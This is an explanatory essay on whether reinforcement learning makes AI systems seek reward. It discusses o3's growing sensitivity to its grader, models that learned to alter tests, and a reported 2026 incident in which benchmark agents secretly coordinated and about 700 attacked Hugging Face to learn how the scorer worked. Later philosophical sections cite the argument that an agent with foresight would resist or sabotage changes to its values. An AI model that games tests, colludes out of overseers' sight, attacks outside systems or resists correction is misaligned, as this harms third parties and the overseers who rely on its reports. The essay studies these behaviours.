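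| Point in o3's training | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Late in training, whether the model kept its promise depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. The differences between the two sets of documents are more informative than the rates themselves. The early copy broke its promise less often after either set than before, perhaps because both mentioned honesty so much. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, also showed a small difference early in training and a large one late.

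A similar trend appeared in trivial matters, such as whether the model wrote single or double quotation marks. Its tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 programming tests, grew during training. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against an invented EU law, so the model hadn't simply become more responsive to any authority that the documents described. However, the growth was clear in only two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two.

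Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained to please either the grader, OpenAI's leadership or users. It correctly identified the first two. The model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader in three of four tests. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since that model had initially favoured the grader, but the method could also exaggerate the grader's influence. A constant bias wouldn't explain why the difference grew during o3's training, since they used the same documents for every copy.

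They also tested two models that had learned *reward hacking*, getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained these models on programming problems and rewarded any solution that passed the tests. Both learned to alter the tests. The table shows how much the frequency with which each model adopted a style of code changed, on average, when the documents switched the grader's preference. It gives this change for each model before and after the training.

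| Model | Original | After learning to reward hack |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents didn't mention altering tests, so the training had apparently taught the models something broader than one trick. The effect was much weaker in Kimi K2.5, which was no more likely, or even less likely, to side with the grader in the promise test after the training.

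These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model act on what it believes the grader rewards, but weaker evidence that the model wants reward. Working out what the grader checks and doing it would have led to high scores on many different problems. The training rule would strengthen that strategy, as it strengthened running right in CoinRun, even if the model didn't value the score itself. A model might also satisfy its grader to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding further training that would change that goal. Højmark and colleagues say that their definition doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

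Højmark and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic on its model Claude Fable 5, in which researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of a grader. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered the reward it got in training, so the representation affected what the model did, as the cheese grids did in the maze network. But a model can use information about a grader without valuing the grader's approval, just as a student who wants to learn history also pays attention to what the examiner asks.

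The o3 results come from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The extra training on documents might also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't measure.

### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence from much longer tasks. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks an agent to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

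*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, which evaluates AI models, is based on six days' work at OpenAI by two METR staff and a Redwood researcher. METR concluded that the main motive for the attack seemed to be to find out how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers.

The course of events supports this. Within hours of their first messages to each other, the agents had found a way to work out any flag without breaking into anything. They kept looking for other methods because they had read a paper about the benchmark and believed that the scorer would reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI hadn't set up that check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed. Their behaviour followed a mistaken belief about what the scorer rewarded. Many were also confident that their task was impossible, which would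 mean there was no legitimate solution to steal. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be broken into through the specified flaw.

The counts of individual motives are less convincing. METR had AI systems read the records of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and tag the reasons they gave. The systems tagged 97 agents as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts. Most agents had both tags, which don't show which reason mattered more. The investigators didn't have time to check the tags in detail, and they found that the AI system doing the analysis often uncritically adopted the agent's point of view. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a single research model, so the 100 agents aren't independent cases.

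METR's conclusion is a reasonable inference about what these agents were trying to do that week, but it is much less informative about what reinforcement learning had taught them to want. The investigation didn't cover how training produced the behaviour, and the attack took place during an evaluation. The agents had been told to use only the specified flaw and that other approaches would fail. An agent that cared about following those instructions wouldn't have tried to fool the scorer. But an agent could have come to care about getting a passing mark because marks had accompanied reward in training, or because it thought a passing mark was what it had been asked for.

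Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail, to get information for the other agents, and some of that information would arrive only after their own run had ended. Many of them believed they had already ruined their chances, so they had little to lose. One abandoned a risky experiment because it might have kept the agent from passing, but another gave up a large remaining budget after other agents urged it to. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had involved cooperating with other agents in certain cases. If that training explains the sacrifices, the agents had learned to help one another because helping had once earned reward, and some kept helping when it could only lower their own score.

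## Whether value transfer explains why learners want things other than reward

Most of the learners described so far pursued something other than their reward signal, such as a poker chip, a lever or the far end of a video-game level. Value transfer is one explanation. Alignment researchers and philosophers have proposed others, and some of them think a capable enough learner would pursue reward itself. They often have different kinds of learner in mind, so it helps to compare three kinds in the same situation.

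### Three learners beside a button

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for each piece of rubbish it puts in a bin, and has done this for long enough to predict the reward accurately. A button beside the bin would give a reward of 10, but the robot has never pressed it. On each turn the robot can bin a piece of rubbish or press the button.

A *cached-value learner* stores a number for each action, here 1 for collecting and 0 for pressing. It ignores the button until it happens to press it. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first press produces an error of 10 and raises the value of pressing to 5, so the learner prefers the button from then on.

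A *reward planner* predicts what each action will lead to and adds up the reward. If it can predict what the button does, it presses it on the first turn. The prediction doesn't have to be certain, because a 10% chance of a reward of 10 is already worth as much as a piece of rubbish.

A *feature planner* makes the same predictions but scores outcomes by the values it has learned for features of the world, such as rubbish being in the bin. It may predict exactly what the button does and still score pressing it at 0, because pressing it puts no rubbish in the bin.

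| Learner | Score for collecting | Score for pressing | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached-value learner | 1 | 0 | Collects |
| Reward planner | 1 | 10 | Presses |
| Feature planner that gives the signal no value | 1 | 0 | Collects |

The feature planner might also have learned to value the reward signal. In training, each piece of rubbish came with one unit of signal, so the robot could have credited either. Suppose it values each unit of signal at s and each piece of rubbish at 1 − s. Collecting a piece then scores 1 whatever s is, as with the coin and the wall in CoinRun, but pressing the button gives ten units of signal and scores 10 × s. The robot will therefore press whenever s is above 0.1. Even with s at 0.2, when it values a piece of rubbish four times as much as a unit of signal, it presses every time.

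### Reward as a cause of behaviour

Some alignment researchers deny that reward is a trained learner's goal. They argue that reward only strengthens the computations that led to it. When a robot is rewarded for binning a piece of rubbish, it has just recognised the rubbish and moved its arm, so training strengthens those computations. Training strengthens thoughts about reward only if the robot was already having them when the reward came. If the robot later learns that pressing a button delivers reward, its training has given it no reason to press it.

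An obvious objection is that mathematicians have proved that some reinforcement-learning methods eventually find the behaviour that earns the most reward. Defenders of the position reply that these proofs assume the learner keeps trying every action. By the same reasoning, a person would end up crossing the world to take a drug if it were rewarding enough. A robot that tried every action in the real world would soon destroy itself. The proofs do apply to a cached-value learner that keeps exploring at random, since it will eventually press the button.

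Another objection is that training selects learners that get a lot of reward, and so should produce learners that want it. The defenders answer that natural selection favoured organisms that spread their genes, yet people seldom aim to do so. Selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. This is a good reply, but it leaves open whether training produces learners that want reward, because training on rubbish alone can't favour either a low s or a high one.

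This position is compatible with value transfer but doesn't depend on it. A network trained without a critic could still learn to collect rubbish skilfully and persistently, so value transfer would be only one way a learner can come to pursue something other than reward.

The position was originally about model-free policy-gradient training, but critics point out that even this kind of training, which does no planning itself, can produce a network that plans. The network that learned to change options after a few failures partly shows this. If its input also showed which option would be rewarded, it would learn to use that information and could switch without failing first, as the reward planner does. At least one defender of the original position has since conceded that language models differ from the robot in another way, because they have already been trained on text about reward before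 reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning could therefore strengthen reasoning about reward from the start, which fits the growing attention of OpenAI's o3 to its grader.

### Desires defined on a model of the world

Byrnes, in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, reaches a similar conclusion about learners that do plan. His planner can't look up the reward an imagined outcome would bring. It gets that information only when the reward arrives, so it has to score its plans by what it has learned. *Reward Function Design* likewise notes that far-sighted plans in actor-critic systems generally depend on the learned values, not the true reward function.

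Byrnes calls these learned scores desires. They attach to concepts in the planner's model of the world, such as "rubbish in the bin". A separate process compares them with the rewards that arrive. If the planner gave an outcome 10 points and the reward was −5, the process lowers that outcome's score. The process has no understanding of the world, so it uses rules of thumb, such as changing the score of whatever the planner was thinking about at the time. The whole system tends towards more reward, but the planner plans for the outcomes it desires.

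This is close to value transfer, with concepts in place of lights and tones. It also allows "my reward signal" to become a desired concept, but Byrnes gives some reasons why it may not become very desirable. One is that if credit goes mainly to what came just before a surprising reward, the signal itself arrives too late. Another is that the first good predictor tends to keep the credit. A child learns that sweets are rewarding, and years later learns that certain brain signals accompany the same reward. By then the sweets already predict the reward, so there is no prediction error left to make the brain signals desirable.

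This is blocking, and it would determine the robot's s. If the robot valued rubbish at 1 before it had a concept of its reward signal, s would stay at 0 and it would not press the button. If it had both concepts from the start and they shared the credit equally, s would be 0.5 and pressing would score 5. So two robots with the same design and the same total reward could make opposite choices because they learned about their reward signals at different times.

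Byrnes distinguishes a weak drive to wirehead (wanting more reward, other things being equal) from a strong one (wanting only reward). He thinks almost everyone has the weak drive and almost nobody has the strong one. He thinks a robot wouldn't necessarily grab a reward button held by a human, but he wouldn't rely on such a button. His caution seems right, since a robot with an s of 0.2 has only a weak drive.

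### Pressing the button without wanting reward

According to another argument, a learner could still wirehead even if reward isn't its goal. A robot's reward signal is physical, such as a number stored in a particular part of its computer. On this view, the robot can't want "reward" in the abstract, but it can want that part of the computer to hold a large number, just as it can want rubbish to be in a bin, because both are facts about the world. Training would reward a robot that had this goal and acted on it. Whether training produces such a robot depends on how powerful the training method is, how easy the signal is to tamper with, and which goals the robot learns most readily.

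The same argument could explain why people don't usually want electrodes in their brains. The brain's reward circuitry works like the cached-value learner, and can't respond to an electrode it has never experienced. The rest of the brain can predict what the electrode would do and avoid it. Addiction happens when people fail to foresee the effect, and the reward circuitry then changes what they want. Some of Olds's rats pressed the lever for long periods, which fits this account because they had no way to foresee the effect.

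A feature planner with foresight has a reason to avoid the button even if it doesn't dislike reward. Suppose it has 100 turns left. If it never presses the button, it will bin 100 pieces of rubbish. If it presses once and learns as the cached-value learner does, it will probably spend the other 99 turns pressing. By its present values, the first future scores 100 and the second 0. It has the same reason to resist any change to its values, including changes its designers want. Byrnes expects such an agent to try by default to sabotage the process that edits its desires.

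Some researchers think more capable learners will come to resemble the reward planner. In their view, people already choose by predicted reward but do it badly, because they imagine a few vivid outcomes and roughly average how good those would feel. Someone who refuses Nozick's experience machine may be reacting to the thought of a grieving family, which outweighs years of pleasure that are harder to picture. A better planner would add up the rewards more accurately.

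Critics reply that many clever people sacrifice pleasure for what they care about. The argument also has a gap, because greater capability improves a learner's predictions but need not change how it scores outcomes. The feature planner could predict the button's effect perfectly and still score it at 0. Varied training might change the scoring. If a robot earns reward for binning rubbish, solving mazes and writing sonnets, rubbish accompanies reward in only one task, while the signal accompanies it in all three, so s could rise.

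Designers also build some systems to search for reward directly. In one common method, a language model writes several answers and the system returns the one that a separate scoring model rates highest. Game programs such as AlphaZero search for moves that lead to a win. Reward is part of what these searches maximise, so it can't be right to claim that all learners aim at reward, or that none do.

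### An end or only a forecast

A sceptic could say that value transfer explains none of this, because transferred value is only a forecast of future reward. Haas's *Reinforcement learning: A brief guide for philosophers of mind* gives the example of grinding coffee beans. Grinding has high expected value because it leads to coffee, but only drinking the coffee is rewarding. On the sceptical view, the robot likewise values collecting rubbish only because it leads to reward, so wanting things other than reward is a way of wanting reward. If the reward stops, the value of collecting falls, as a forecast should when it proves wrong.

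This works well for the person with the coffee grinder, who stops grinding when told there is no hot water, but less well for the cached-value learner. Its stored 1 contains no record of what collecting leads to, so telling the learner that the reward has stopped would make no difference. To want something as a means, a learner has to connect it in some way with an end, and this one doesn't. Calling the stored number a "forecast" describes how it arose and what would make it accurate, but doesn't imply that the learner is aiming at what is forecast.

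The fall in value after reward stops also does not show that collecting was only a means, because people's ends change with experience too. Butlin, in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, describes a person's innate reward function as their most fundamental values, and counts ice cream, books and particular friendships among the things people must learn to value. These learned values depend on a person's circumstances, as a friendship depends on two people having met, but that does not make the friendship a means to something else.

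Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, argues from experiments that learned cues can become ends. He describes a planner that has beliefs about what leads to what and a list of how desirable each outcome is. A fridge might score 0 and the chocolate inside it 10, so opening the fridge is only a means. He asks whether learning can add new entries to this list. His main evidence is the devaluation result for food cues, which he credits to John Parkinson and colleagues (2005). The rats still worked for the cue after the food had started to make them ill, so Rigoli concludes that the cue's cached value had entered the list.

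Rigoli describes a 2008 study that provides some support for separating the two ways of wanting a cue. Kathryn Burke and colleagues damaged rats' orbitofrontal cortex, and the results suggest that this region helps rats work for a cue as a means to food but isn't needed when they work for the cue itself.

A sceptic can still reply that the rats were relying on a prediction of reward that was out of date but had not yet been corrected. To answer this, an experimenter would have to show that rats keep working for the cue after ample chance to learn that it no longer leads to reward, but they generally stop. Since extinguished responses can return, Rigoli suggests that extinction may hide a cue's value without removing it. Nobody has established whether this happens with cues that animals *work* for.

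The devaluation result therefore shows that the cue's attraction doesn't depend on the food's current value. So the cue isn't an ordinary means, like the coffee grinder, but the result doesn't show that a rat, or a retired sailor, would keep the learned value permanently.

Rigoli also suggests why evolution might have produced animals that treat means as ends. No one can work out every consequence of every move in chess, and the same was probably true of hunting. If money leads to good things in most situations, it is simpler to seek money without asking each time what it is for. He distinguishes this from having a subgoal. A person who goes into business only to get rich has a subgoal, and would drop it if they found a quicker way.

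### What counts as a desire

Philosophers have used the same theory of reward to say what a desire is. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder argued in 2014 that to desire something for its own sake is to be organised so that getting it counts as a reward, meaning that it contributes to the signal that drives learning. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, instead ties desire to the reward that the brain predicts, objecting that Arpaly and Schroeder's account picks out the wrong part of the system.

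Pober imagines Marge, who expects to hate frog legs, tries them out of politeness and loves them. On the original theory, she had all along wanted something that frog legs provide, perhaps anything that tastes like chicken. On Pober's theory, she gained a desire for frog legs when she learned to expect reward from them. He also imagines Homer, whose mouth waters when he sees a chocolate bar he loved as a child, but who finds it far too sweet when he eats it. Most people would say that Homer wanted the bar, and Pober's theory implies that he did. On the original theory, he wanted a remembered taste and wrongly believed the bar would provide it.

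His main argument is that desires must be active before the desired thing arrives, because they make people act to get it. The brain can register a reward only after it arrives, which is too late to prompt that action.

Arpaly and Schroeder had considered this alternative and rejected it because predictions are true or false and desires are neither. Pober replies that a person can both predict and want sunshine in Boston tomorrow. The two attitudes have the same content, but if the day is cloudy, the person should give up the prediction but not the desire. This reply only partly succeeds, because the reward system predicts how rewarding the sunshine will be. If a sunny day proves disappointing, the system revises that prediction much as a person would revise a belief.

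The theories disagree about the cached-value learner before it has pressed the button. On the original theory, if registering the press would produce reward, the learner already desires something about pressing, even if it never touches the button. On the revised theory, it has no such desire until the first press gives it a prediction.

Under both theories, a cue can gain value without the learner coming to desire it. Pober would say that when Schultz's monkeys responded to the light, they wanted juice and the light activated that desire. He accepts that cues can also come to be desired for their own sake, but his theory doesn't explain how. Rigoli's rats are more relevant to that question than Schultz's monkeys.

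The choice of theory also affects how we judge people with addictions. Addictive drugs seem to inflate the brain's prediction of reward. Arpaly and Schroeder hold that the extra motivation this produces isn't part of the person's desire, so it makes an addicted person less blameworthy. If Pober is right, the inflated prediction *is* the desire, and any excuse has to rest on something else.

### Goals before rewards

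Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, reverse the usual order of explanation. A video game awards points, but nothing in nature does. An animal has only sensations, such as the taste of an apple, and has to work out their value for itself. They propose that people and animals have desired states, or *setpoints*, and that reward is progress towards them:

reward = distance from the goal before − distance from the goal after

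The distance can combine several needs. Suppose an animal is short of 4 units of water and 3 units of food. If we combine these like the sides of a right-angled triangle, its distance from the goal is 5. One unit of water reduces the distance to about 4.24, a reward of 0.76, while one unit of food reduces it to about 4.47, a reward of 0.53. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people also learn setpoints for things such as professional status or financial security. A student can decide to become a lawyer and then choose whatever brings that goal closer, without comparing the total reward of every possible career.

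If the robot's goal is a clean floor, each piece of rubbish it bins gives it a reward of 1. Pressing a button that doesn't change the floor gives it no reward. On this account, people want things other than reward because the goal comes first and reward only measures progress towards it. The account also predicts that the robot will stop when the floor is clean. Juechems and Summerfield cite taxi drivers who work until they have earned a fixed amount and go home early even on busy days.

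Self-stimulation is harder to explain this way. A rat that presses for 26 hours doesn't seem to be approaching any setpoint, unless the current mimics progress toward one without bringing the rat any closer. Juechems and Summerfield accept that animals do some things purely for pleasure, such as drinking saccharin, and that their mechanism probably works alongside others.

In the 2026 talk *Evidentialism about Reward*, the philosopher de Font-Reaulx argues that the goal-based view leads to a regress about where goals come from. People presumably acquire goals by learning, but learning needs something to aim at, which the goal was supposed to provide. He also doubts that a wish to prove a difficult theorem could play the same role in the mind as a need for calories.

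Imitation might stop the regress. Rigoli proposes that people sometimes adopt the ends they see others pursue, without any reward to either person. People could then gain new ends just by copying, without value transfer. The evidence is thin so far. In a 1961 experiment, children who had watched an adult attack a doll were more likely to attack it later, though nobody had rewarded the adult. The children may have adopted the adult's end, or they may have learned only that attacking the doll was something they could do. In another study, reading about someone who sought money made people pursue money more, but only if they already cared about it.

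### Reward signals as evidence

De Font-Reaulx also rejects the view that people ultimately want the signals that food, sex and safety produce. On that view, science and love would be mere means to those signals, and the best life would be spent pressing a button that produced them. He thinks both rival views wrongly assume that what updates a learner's values must also be what the learner is trying to achieve.

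He proposes that reward signals do only the first job. They are evidence about a hidden quantity that he calls *basic value*, which the mind tries to estimate and obtain. He compares this with depth perception, where signals from the eye help the brain judge how far away a tree is, but the judgement is about the tree, not the signals. A manufactured reward is like an optical illusion, and a person who knows its source can discount it. People can also revise their values by reasoning, as when someone wants a doughnut less after reading that it contains 600 calories. *Reward is the evidence from which we learn about our values*, an online discussion of a similar idea, gives the example of a sadist who feels good when he hurts people but doesn't want to hurt them and avoids doing so.

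A learner of this kind would weight the button's reward of 10 by the probability that the signal was genuine evidence. If it put that probability at 5% and otherwise valued pressing at 0, pressing would be worth 0.5 and it would keep collecting rubbish. At 20%, pressing would be worth 2 and it would press the button.

One objection is that this is no longer reinforcement learning. De Font-Reaulx answers that the standard theory is the special case in which the signal and the target are the same. He adds that an ordinary TD learner will still learn the right values if the signal equals basic value on average. It won't learn them if, for example, the target is healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar.

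That answer weakens his explanation of why people don't wirehead. A plain TD learner has no way to discount a signal, so after one press it would prefer the button, as the cached-value learner does. To resist, it would need a separate ability to recognise misleading rewards, and that ability would explain most of the resistance.

The other objection is that basic value sounds mysterious. De Font-Reaulx replies that basic value is defined by its role in the mind, as a quantity that motivates in proportion to its size. He argues that we could explain the behaviour of a man who lives for holiness even if nothing in the world is holy. On this view, nothing is simply an end or a means, because every motive is an estimate of basic value. The sceptic was then right that learned value is a forecast, but it forecasts basic value rather than reward.

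The comparison with depth is weakest here. The tree is at an actual distance, and a person who misjudges it can check by walking over. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether anything in the world makes an estimate of basic value correct. If nothing does, it is hard to say why the button's reward is misleading and the reward for rubbish is genuine, except that the learner already trusts only the second.
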